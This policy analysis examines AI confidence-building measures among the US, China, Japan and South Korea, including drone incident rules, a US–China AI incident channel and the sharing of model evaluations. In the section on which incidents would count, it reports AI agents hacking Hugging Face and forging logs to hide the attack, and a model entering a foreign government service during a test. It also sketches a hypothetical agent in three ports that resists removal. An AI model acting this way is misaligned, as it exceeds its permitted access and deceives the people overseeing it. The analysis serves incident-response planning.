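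Japan's rules go further on paper. In June 2025 the defence ministry issued a guideline for researching and developing equipment that uses AI. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning* (Hinata-Yamaguchi, 2026) notes that the guideline emphasises keeping a human "in" or "on" the loop, meaning a person either takes part in the decision or supervises it. Japan also says it does not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

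The Japanese guideline is aimed at domestic partners and allies more than at rivals. According to Hinata-Yamaguchi, the ministry wants to reassure universities and companies that hesitate to work with the armed forces, and to persuade allies that Japan can keep secrets. Those are good reasons to expect Tokyo to take the guideline seriously, since researchers at home can withdraw their cooperation. But it covers how equipment is developed more than how commanders use it. The ministry also faces a competing pressure, because the Self-Defense Forces cannot recruit enough people and it sees automation as a large part of the answer.

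South Korea's position on military AI is easier to find in the international texts it has sponsored than in its domestic law. Its main AI law, in force since January 2026, does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security. Any limits on the military's use of AI therefore have to come from the defence ministry's own rules and from declarations such as the Seoul blueprint. Those declarations matter more in South Korea than they might elsewhere, because the government has publicly endorsed them and spent a good deal of diplomatic effort on them.

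China has set out its position mainly in papers for the UN. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as having five features: they are lethal, work without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and expand their own abilities in unexpected ways. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, very few real systems would qualify, and an armed drone with a working off switch would be acceptable. China has published no equivalent of the American directive, and its armed forces are pursuing "intelligentisation", the spread of AI through every part of military operations.

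The four governments could start by comparing these rules. Each could explain what an officer must do before an autonomous weapon fires, using an invented case to avoid revealing a real system. The exchange would not prove that anyone follows the rules, but it might show Chinese and American officials that they use *human control* to mean different things.

### Conduct that other ships can see

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would regulate conduct that rivals can observe.

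Governments could not extend the old agreement to drones unchanged, because it leaves the safe distance to a captain's judgement. Software needs a more exact rule, such as staying 500 metres away unless the other vessel is in distress. Radar can show when a drone has broken an exact rule, but such a rule also makes the drone predictable, and a rival could exploit that. If Japanese drone boats always gave way at 500 metres, a few Chinese ships could push them out of any area. A navy would therefore want some freedom to vary its drones' response, or a matching rule that crewed ships must not crowd the drones.

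A 2024 CNAS study, whose tabletop exercise tested rules of this kind, sorts possible measures for uncrewed craft by whether a rival could check them. Other crews can see a craft's lights, markings, position and speed, and sometimes whether it is armed. They can also compare the identity it broadcasts with what their own sensors show. They cannot readily tell who really owns it, how many more there are, or whether a remote operator is steering it. Because trust is low, CNAS recommends limiting agreements to what other crews can check, since promises about the rest would mostly lead to accusations.

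That weakens the case for lights that mark a vessel as autonomous, and a captain trying to avoid a collision may not care much whether a person is steering the other vessel. The study also proposes more practical measures, including radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach whoever is responsible for a drone, a signal for loss of control, and a promise not to blind the sensors that drones use to avoid collisions. It also suggests that the two sides keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, although this is one of the promises that would be hard to check.

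The study proposes three stages. The United States would first announce its own rules, together with countries such as Japan and South Korea, and keep the right to suspend them. It would then raise a short list of changes in its regular maritime talks with China. A full agreement would come last. Either side could exempt its drones from most of the rules at any time, which makes the commitment easier to accept but also means it could disappear in the first days of a crisis.

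The existing rules have gaps. The code for unplanned encounters that all four navies accept mentions uncrewed aircraft, but CNAS thinks new or amended agreements are necessary for uncrewed ships. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been working on rules for autonomous merchant ships. In 2024 it planned to issue voluntary guidance in 2025 and binding rules in 2028, but it has since postponed both. Navies could wait for that work or write simpler rules themselves.

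China has some reason to take part. Its military doctrine stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which a drone that started a fight by mistake would undermine. But Chinese experts tend to think that verification favours the stronger side and that trust has to come before it. CNAS adds that China prefers multilateral verification to bilateral. The naval symposium that produced the encounter code may therefore be a better forum than talks with Washington alone, particularly because Japan and South Korea are members.

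### A drone boat hits a Japanese destroyer

Suppose a ten-metre Chinese drone boat hits a Japanese destroyer in international waters in the East China Sea at three in the morning, injuring two sailors. The boat had been following the destroyer for an hour, then turned sharply and sped up half a minute before the collision. A second drone boat is two kilometres away and still approaching.

Under present arrangements, the Japanese captain calls on the usual radio channel and gets no reply. The boat may have a fault, its link may be down, or an operator may have rammed the destroyer on purpose. The captain has a few minutes to decide whether to fire on the second boat. Officials in Tokyo can protest through the embassy or ask for a call on the ministers' hotline, but judging by past cases, they may wait a long time for an answer. By morning each government has probably accused the other. Beijing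 could say that the destroyer was jamming the boat, and Tokyo would have no agreed way to respond.

An incidents agreement would have changed the encounter before the collision. Both boats would have broadcast an identity, and the captain would have had a radio frequency for reaching the people responsible for them. If a boat had come within the agreed distance, the destroyer's radar record would have shown the violation, so the captain could have complained at two o'clock instead of wondering what the boat was doing.

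The largest gain comes in the minutes after the impact. Chinese operators would have a duty to stop or turn back every drone boat in the area, whatever had caused the accident. If the second boat turns away, the captain has a good reason not to fire and doesn't have to take anyone's word for it. If it keeps coming, the captain knows the operators have either lost control of it too or don't want to stop it, which is alarming but gives the captain a much clearer basis for a decision. China would then send a short message through naval channels with the boat's type, whether it carries explosives, and whether the operators still have contact with it. The Japanese crew would need to know about explosives before they went near the wreck.

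A loss-of-control signal might also help, but an attacker could switch it on to excuse an attack. The navies could discourage this by agreeing that anyone may disable or tow a boat showing the signal. Any owner who used the signal would then risk handing over the boat, so even an honest owner might leave it off if the boat carried secret equipment.

The wreck could start a second dispute. Japan would want to examine the software and sensors to find out whether the collision was deliberate. China would want its property back, as the United States did after a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone in 2016. An agreement could set a deadline for returning wrecks, or at least commit both sides to discuss the matter at a scheduled meeting. Japan and China have no working naval review, so they would need to restart their yearly talks or use a meeting of the wider symposium.

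Some problems would remain. Before discussing a collision near the Senkaku Islands, the two governments would disagree about whose waters the boat was in. If a coast guard or a private contractor had been operating the boat, a rule between navies might not apply. If China had intended the collision, the agreement would not have prevented it, though Japan would have better evidence to show its own public and Washington, such as a second boat that failed to turn back.

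### Is a promise worth having if nobody can check it?

Critics of declarations can point to the American record since 2024. The United States endorsed the text in Seoul and then declined to sign the one in A Coruña, and it changed its vote on the UN resolution within a year. It risked little by doing so because nothing visible depended on either text. Jin describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government fears that the other will sign, cheat and gain an advantage. American sceptics fear something similar from Beijing, and CNAS agrees that China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal calls for vigilance.

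Defenders of declarations argue that they tell other governments what to expect and give officials words to use when something goes wrong. They do not usually claim that declarations can be verified. CNAS's 2026 article makes a version of this case for talks between Trump and Xi. It argues that an established American policy lets diplomats speak clearly about it, and that an exchange of views may help each side tell an accident from an intended use of a weapon. Declarations can also be useful inside a government, because an officer in Beijing or Washington who thinks a new weapon leaves people too little control has a stronger argument if the president has publicly promised to keep weapons under human control.

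The strength of this reply depends on the text, because an official can only invoke words that the other side accepts as its own. Both governments published the 2024 nuclear statement, so if reports emerged that one of them planned to automate its launch orders, the other could quote the statement and ask for an explanation. It probably could not prove a breach, so the statement is worth having but does not justify relaxing any precaution. Bessent's account of the 2026 understanding is not an agreed text. If it were quoted to a Chinese diplomat, the diplomat could answer that Xi had spoken of human control in general, and could cite Xinhua.

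Rules of conduct meet the same test, and breaches can be backed by evidence. A captain who reports that a drone came within 500 metres can support the claim with a radar track. Crews also know from the rules what to do before anyone has reason to complain. For most encounters between ships and aircraft, rules of conduct are more useful than declarations, but they cannot replace a nuclear declaration because radar cannot show who decided to launch a missile.

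Japan and South Korea have a further reason to prefer amendments to the naval code. Both presidential understandings are between the United States and China, so if a Chinese drone injured Japanese sailors, Japan would have no standing to invoke either one and would have to ask the United States to raise the incident. Under an amended code, a Japanese officer could complain directly.

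## Observed practice: the AI incident channel and notification

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. By 6 December neither government had said which offices would run it, what they would report or how quickly they would answer. Japan and South Korea have no part in it, although an incident that crosses borders in Northeast Asia could easily reach them first.

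### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their experts should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed before Biden left office. Three weeks after the meeting, Ruhl (2024) warned in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that the diplomats would need practical measures quickly if they wanted to be more than "a talk shop".

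The next official talks devoted to AI came more than two years later. After Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue between the two governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would also start discussions, probably within four to eight weeks, on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Karson and Koh). Fudan University (2026) judged that the summit had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework". But the eight weeks passed without a meeting, and in July the talks were reportedly set for September (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

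*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Washington hoped to cooperate with Beijing on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested that American and Chinese AI companies police themselves and share information to prevent them. Washington also planned to complain that Chinese firms were training models on the output of American ones. Chinese officials saw the talks as a major result for the coming summit, and had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

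Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng focused on trade and AI when they met in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI part a first dialogue, held under the existing trade consultation mechanism. The two countries agreed on a channel at the end of that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, late enough that *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) still reported on 25 September that the presidents had finished without a formal agreement on AI.

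### Two versions of one agreement

The U.S. and Chinese governments published separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the White House text, the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue. The wording on the incident channel is nearly identical. Both governments agreed "to establish" one, and neither text describes it as already open.

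The term SI is vague, so it is also unclear which incidents belong in the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House said the leaders chose the new term for the emerging technologies the arrangement covers. Beijing might therefore count a fault in older software that steers harbour cranes as an incident, while Washington might not. A shared list of examples would settle this more easily than arguing about the name.

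The texts also give different dates for the next exchange. The White House promised it "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026", the wording that Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also uses. An October meeting would have satisfied only the American wording. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and at what level, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry suggested asking the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

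Expectations then shifted to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting there would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi spoke for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Bessent discussed AI on television the next day and presented human involvement in military decisions as the achievement. He did not mention the channel in the remarks that AsiaOne carried.

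It is not publicly known whether the dialogue met in November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If neither is true, both governments missed a date they had set two months earlier.

| Question | Public position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is the channel open? | Both governments agreed to establish it, and neither has announced that it works |
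| Who leads the dialogue? | Bessent for the United States. He Lifeng met him in New York, but China has not publicly named a head |
| Who staffs the channel? | Not public |
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones, with no published threshold |
| How fast must a notice or a reply be? | Prompt, with no figure |
| What happens after an alert? | Not public |

Having economic officials in charge has some advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and have direct access to their presidents, and trade talks have continued through disputes that stopped military talks. But a finance ministry has no reason to keep AI specialists on duty at night. The link to trade also means either side could withhold cooperation in a tariff dispute, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In early September, one of Chen's anonymous sources said that China might consider alternatives to He, such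 as Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top leadership who coordinates AI and chip policy.

### Three proposals

The governments have published little about the channel, so outside proposals give the best idea of how it could work. Two come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They differ from Ruhl's earlier plan mainly on whether the channel should cover military incidents.

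Ruhl's proposed channel would cover both civilian and military AI, using either a new hotline or an explicit agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants to tell China that anything the drone does is unintended. In another, China learns that a model from a third country's laboratory is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China would then be reporting another country's accident, a situation the Cold War agreements hardly provided for.

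Ruhl also suggests an AI version of the 1971 accidents agreement, with advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. The advance notice proposal is now outdated because it relied on an executive order, revoked by Trump in January 2025, under which companies told the US government about such training runs. Advance notice would also reveal much more about a country's plans than an accident report would.

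Karson and Koh propose a narrower, voluntary channel that would carry only technical facts about incidents and be run by civilian agencies. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the nuclear risk reduction centre, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI models. They think the CAC could pass a notice to technical staff before it went up the political hierarchy. That would be valuable if it worked, but Chinese officials have a record of waiting for instructions, which gives some reason for doubt.

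The other IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, starts from regular meetings instead of an emergency line. A coordinating group would oversee military and non-military subgroups, with people from industry as well as government. They would agree on definitions, exchange information, write the notification procedures and review incidents. Existing defence channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone hitting a ship.

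This division of labour seems sensible, because a naval officer is the right person to explain a drone's course and a civilian specialist is better placed to explain what a stolen model can do. But the two desks would need to be able to reach each other within minutes, because an escaped model could enter a military network. Russia's failure to pass on the Norwegian rocket notice in 1995 shows what can happen when a warning arrives at the wrong ministry. One solution is to staff the centre from both sides, as the American nuclear centre does with a director from the State Department and a serving senior officer as deputy. Karson and Koh would give the deputy's post in an AI centre to CAISI. A military liaison officer on each side could connect the two desks.

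### Attacks that a state may have ordered

Karson and Koh would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" through other mechanisms and keep arguments about attribution out of the channel. If officials used the channel to accuse the other side of hacking, that side would soon stop answering, and technical staff would need political clearance for every message.

Nobody knows at the start of an incident who is responsible. Security experts from the US and China have warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government with minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports. That government would mostly want to know whether the other side did it on purpose. If staff had to rule out a state attack before using the channel, they couldn't use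 it when it would help most.

A workable version would apply the exclusion later. At first, governments could use the channel to report any suspected AI incident without saying who was to blame. If one government concluded that the other had ordered the attack, diplomats would handle the accusation, but technical messages about containing the damage would continue. Otherwise a government could shut the channel down just by making an accusation.

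### What would count

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems such as a gradual loss of accuracy. Two events in 2026 show why the requirement for an urgent, large-scale response matters.

In July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and forged logs to hide what they had done. Chen reports that OpenAI and security researchers described the attack publicly at the end of August. Nobody was hurt, and it is debatable whether the event needed a large-scale response. But many governments would have wanted to know at once, if only to check their own networks for similar agents.

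The month before, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service that publishes health insurance statistics, during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The event would meet a threshold based on entering a foreign government's system without permission, but not one based on damage.

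A single threshold therefore works poorly. A high one means the channel carries perhaps one message in several years, while a low one makes staff sort through minor faults and sends reports of companies' embarrassing mistakes to Beijing. Karson and Koh propose a three-tier framework. For example, the top tier could be for emergencies that threaten lives, the middle tier for incidents that have crossed a border or might do so, and the lowest for a monthly exchange about small cases. The middle tier would have covered both 2026 events.

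Both events also involved models from an American company. If most incidents continued to come from American laboratories, most notices would go from Washington to Beijing. Karson and Koh think the channel is safest from political bargaining when both governments see similar risks and benefits, and they find signs of this. Xi has warned about technology escaping control, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. But this shared view would be harder to sustain if the notices went mostly one way. Notices from governments whose networks had been attacked would make the exchange more balanced, since the victim's country often sees the damage first.

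### From the first message to the review

An agreed form can keep the first message short. It might contain:

- when the sender discovered the incident and whether it is still going on;
- what the AI system has done, and to which kinds of network or equipment;
- whether anyone is hurt or in danger;
- what the owner is doing to stop it;
- what the receiving country can do to protect itself;
- the name and number of a person who will answer questions.

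The sender would leave out how the system failed. Negotiators could adapt existing categories, such as those in the common framework for reporting AI incidents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Karson and Koh recommend this framework as one starting point.

It makes more sense to count a notification deadline from when a government learns of an incident than from when the incident begins. The Hugging Face agents had worked for months without anyone noticing, according to Chen, so a 24-hour limit from the beginning would have passed before anyone knew of the incident. Officials could, for instance, have two hours to send the basic facts and three days to send a fuller account. The receiver also needs a deadline, because unanswered messages have been the main failure in past crises between Washington and Beijing. An acknowledgement within 15 minutes would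 commit the duty officer to nothing but would at least show that somebody had read the message.

*Confidentiality* protects companies and prevents others from exploiting a weakness before engineers can repair it. But governments may not keep promises of secrecy, as China's release of the naval radio recording in 2025 suggests. The rules should also state whether the receiver may share a notice with a third country, which matters a great deal to Japan and South Korea.

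Test messages show whether the equipment works and whether anyone is monitoring it. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees the nuclear risk reduction centres as a possible model but warns against copying their limitations. Daily tests between Washington and Beijing would cost almost nothing, but they would not prepare staff to judge an ambiguous incident. The two sides would also need occasional exercises with invented cases.

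*Follow-up* gives a government something in return for reporting an incident honestly. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche notes that the two countries do not share criteria for sending a notice or an understanding of how to respond to one. Meeting after each serious case could help them develop both, and the yearly naval reviews show that officers can discuss an accident without agreeing on who was at fault.

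### Would each government know in time?

An incident usually involves a developer, whose system caused it, and a victim, whose network is harmed. In all four countries, the rules requiring victims to report cyberattacks are older and mostly stricter than the reporting rules for AI developers. A government is therefore more likely to learn quickly that someone has attacked its ports than that one of its companies has lost control of a model.

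The *United States* has no general federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary framework for checking the cybersecurity of frontier models before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office may then inform the federal government.

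Fifteen days is far too long for an emergency. If a developer took all fifteen, and state and federal officials then took a day each, Beijing would hear on the seventeenth day. The definition also has gaps. A company that discovered the theft of a model would not have to report it under this law until the theft led to death or injury. The forged logs in the Hugging Face case might be reportable, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

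*China* has the tightest deadlines. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a fairly serious cyber incident, and most other network operators have had four. Beijing should therefore learn quickly about damage inside China. The rules are less clearly suited to cases where a Chinese model causes harm only abroad. Even after a prompt report to the CAC, Beijing may still be slow to decide to tell Washington.

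*South Korea* requires online service providers to report a network intrusion within 24 hours of discovering it. Its AI law requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for managing risks and responding to accidents, but does not set a similarly short deadline for reporting accidents to the government.

*Japan* relies most on cooperation. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, the government can look into harmful cases and companies are expected to help, but the Act sets no fines or reporting deadline. A separate 2025 law, which takes effect in stages, requires operators of essential infrastructure to report intrusions.

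Karson and Koh call incident reporting in both the United States and China underdeveloped, but argue against waiting for it to improve before setting up a channel. They are probably right, since a channel takes time to negotiate and would give officials a reason to ask companies for faster reports. Until reporting improves, a missing notice may only mean that the government does not know about the incident.

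### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

The most recent notification case involved a discovery rather than an accident. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after the United States briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

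There is no public record of whether Washington briefed Tokyo, Seoul or Beijing before the announcement. It may have done so privately, and Tokyo and Seoul, as allies, would have had the strongest claim to advance notice. There is also no indication that officials used the new channel.

By most definitions this was not an AI incident, because the models did what researchers had asked of them. The result could still affect every country that uses the algorithms, including China. A government that knows of such a weakness has a strong motive to keep it secret, since it might use it to read a rival's messages. Any agreement would have to specify whether dangerous discoveries count as incidents. Washington and Beijing may well exclude them, in which case a channel for AI emergencies would not cover some of the most important discoveries made with AI.

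### An agent in three ports

Suppose that early one Monday morning, container terminals in Busan, Yokohama and Shanghai start to lose track of their containers at the same time. Cranes stop and lorries queue outside the gates. Technicians find an AI agent in the scheduling software. It keeps changing its methods as they try to remove it, and they cannot tell who launched it. The damage could be serious. In 2023, ransomware stopped container handling at the Japanese port of Nagoya for more than two days.

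In the first hours, each port tells its own government. Beijing will probably hear first because of its one-hour rule. No agreement obliges any of the three governments to tell the others. Shipping companies with vessels waiting at all three ports may well notice the pattern before any ministry does.

The first useful notice would simply be "our port has the same problem". A government could send it without admitting fault or knowing who owns the agent. Japan might suspect China if it knew only about the problem in Yokohama and Busan, but would have less reason to once it learned that Shanghai had it too. China may prefer to hide the trouble for as long as it can, although anyone who tracks ships would soon see them queuing.

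A direct route for this notice already exists below the political level. The national computer emergency response teams of China, Japan and South Korea belong to APCERT, a regional network that runs yearly drills. Their staff could exchange the addresses of the attacking servers that morning. This could help stop the agent, but it would not settle whether a rival had sent it, because the teams could not give assurances on behalf of their governments.

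Answering that takes longer and depends on where the agent came from.

| Origin of the agent | Who could identify it | How Beijing or Washington would hear | How Tokyo and Seoul would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that an American company runs on its own servers | The company, from account records | The company tells Washington, which uses the channel to tell Beijing | From Washington, as allies |
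| A model that a Chinese company runs on its own servers | The company, from account records | The company tells Beijing, which uses the channel to tell Washington | From Washington, if it may pass the notice on, or from Beijing through embassies |
| A freely downloadable model on rented servers | Perhaps nobody for days | Whoever finds evidence would have to volunteer it | From each other, their technical teams or Washington |

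If the agent runs on an American company's servers, Japan and South Korea depend on the company and the US government to warn them. The company has no general duty to tell them, and American officials decide when to share what they learn. Four on Monday morning in Yokohama is Sunday afternoon in Washington, so the speed of the warning would also depend on weekend staffing.

If the agent comes from a Chinese company, Beijing might tell Washington that the company had lost control of it and was shutting it down. Tokyo would badly need to know this, but if the channel's rules kept notices between the two parties, Washington would have to get Beijing's permission to share the notice or break its promise of confidentiality. China could also tell Japan directly, but its embassy would have to explain the accident to a government it has hardly been speaking to. Seoul is a little better placed because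 its working relations with Beijing are less strained, but the military hotlines between them cover ships and aircraft, not ports.

Downloadable models are the most difficult case because their developers cannot see who is running them or switch them off. Even an honest developer in Beijing or California could confirm only what the model can do, and the company renting out the servers might be in a country outside these arrangements.

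### Two parties or four

Karson and Koh favour a bilateral channel because the United States and China lead in frontier AI, and because fewer parties mean less coordination and fewer competing agendas. Current politics also favour a bilateral channel, since Xi and Takaichi have not held a one-on-one meeting since their dispute over Taiwan began, and a four-party agreement could get stuck before anyone had drafted the form. Two governments can also keep a notice secret more easily than four. They need only one link, whereas four governments communicating separately need six, each with its own staff and tests.

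The argument for including Japan and South Korea is that an accident can harm any country whose systems it reaches. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI models disrupted a German website as well as the systems already mentioned, and neither Germany nor Australia belongs to the new channel. In the ports case, three of the four governments have damaged ports, and all three would have to go through the fourth. Four-party membership would also let Tokyo and Seoul compare an explanation with their own observations.

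China may not want a small regional group. Two days after the September agreement, its foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but said it was willing to keep talking with Washington, Xinhua reported. Trump's objection to global rules is less of an obstacle, because a duty to report accidents does not limit what American companies may build.

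The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, takes a wider approach. The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). They include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Companies made the promise themselves, which is new and useful because a developer could in principle send a warning without waiting for Washington. But without a deadline or a threshold, a company could wait for weeks and still say it had kept its promise.

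Washington and Beijing could keep the channel bilateral and still solve much of the problem by letting either government immediately share the protective part of a notice with any country under attack. That part would cover, for example, what to disconnect and which servers to block. The two governments would keep anything about the company or the cause between themselves unless the sender agreed to share it. Japan and South Korea could each name an office to receive these messages and could send their own reports back the same way.

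Under this rule, Tokyo and Seoul would still rely on American officials to decide that they were affected and to call them promptly. They could reduce that dependence by using their emergency response teams, which already work with their Chinese counterparts, and by asking developers that operate in their countries to warn them directly. Karson and Koh want to let more participants join the channel later, but Japan and South Korea would do best to ask for the rule before Washington and Beijing settle the other rules.

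## Observed practice: sharing evaluations of AI models

A government notified of an escaped AI model needs some idea of what the model can do, and sharing evaluations could give officials that knowledge before the emergency. The United States, Japan and South Korea already compare test methods through a ten-member international network that does not include China. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models. By 6 December, neither government had announced such an exchange.

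### What there is to share

A government can share some parts of an evaluation and keep the rest secret. The table lists the parts roughly from least to most sensitive.

| What governments share | Example | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | An agreed meaning for "AI incident" | Which risks the other side takes seriously |
| Test methods | How many attempts a model gets at each task | How good the testers are, and sometimes how to get more out of a model |
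| Benign test sets | Fraud scenarios in Korean and Japanese | The questions, which a developer could train on |
| Summary results | A model resisted 60 per cent of fraud attempts | Roughly how well the safeguards work |
| Dangerous-capability results | Which steps of a cyberattack a model can carry out | What the model could do as a weapon, and perhaps which defences it beats |
| Access to a model | An account for foreign testers | Whatever the testers have time to look for |

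*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether sharing a given kind of safety work would speed up AI progress in general, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets or make sabotage easier. It argues that rivals can cooperate more easily on written protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who should report what to whom. Unofficial groups have already done some work on shared terms.

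Test methods are also mostly harmless to share, except for *elicitation*, which means prompting or equipping a model to perform at its best so that testers can learn the most it can do. Telling early language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A government that explains how it got a model to plan a better cyberattack therefore also shows others how to plan better cyberattacks. That explanation may be more sensitive than the model's score, so the order in the table is only approximate.

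A test set becomes less useful if its questions end up in a model's training data, because the model's score rises even though the model is no safer. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that testers publish the purpose and method of an evaluation but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about chemical weapons or ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

Results on dangerous capabilities are much harder to share. To estimate what a model could do to a country's power grid, testers may need to know where the grid is weak. A precise test also gives a developer who wants a dangerous model a target to train toward. Giving foreign testers access to the model itself is riskier still, because they could collect its answers and train their own model on them, as Washington already accuses Chinese firms of doing. Outsiders allowed into the host's testing systems could also leave malicious code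 behind.

### The bodies that would do it

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. It tests commercial models for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also tests foreign models, and the Commerce Department expects it to defend American interests in international standards work. CAISI is a possible partner for Chinese testers, but it also tests Chinese models itself.

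Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute studies evaluation methods and has published guides to safety testing and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 at a government-funded electronics research centre, and the country's AI law gives it a legal basis. Neither institute can simply order a foreign company to hand over an unreleased model, so they rely on public models and developers' cooperation.

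Several Chinese bodies do parts of this work. The closest to a formal counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of universities, laboratories and state research bodies that introduced itself in Paris in February 2025. It was set up mainly to represent Chinese work abroad and does not run a national testing programme. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, has organised safety commitments, and Bucknall and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies signed the first batch. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests frontier models for severe risks and publishes results. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, holds the legal power over companies.

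CAISI would therefore have to decide whom to talk to. The laboratory in Shanghai could discuss test design in detail but could not commit the Chinese government to anything. The regulator could make commitments for the government but is less of a research body. A useful exchange would probably need both, with one named office in Beijing responsible for answering letters.

### The network and China's place outside it

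Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the network has refocused on the science behind testing. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, Britain coordinates the network and took on that role around the time of a meeting in San Diego.

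UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members met in Seoul in summer 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains to outside testers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep logs. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

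China is not in the network, but it and the United States were among the 30 countries that contributed to an interim scientific report on advanced AI in May 2024. Chinese testers can also read the guidance that the network's members have published. They miss the direct contact between staff, who run the same test and then try to find out why their results differ.

### What happened when governments tested together

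The network's three published joint exercises are the best evidence on whether evaluation sharing works in practice. All the participants were friendly governments, so the difficulties they met were technical ones that rivals would also face.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. NIST says the members ran it on two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results.

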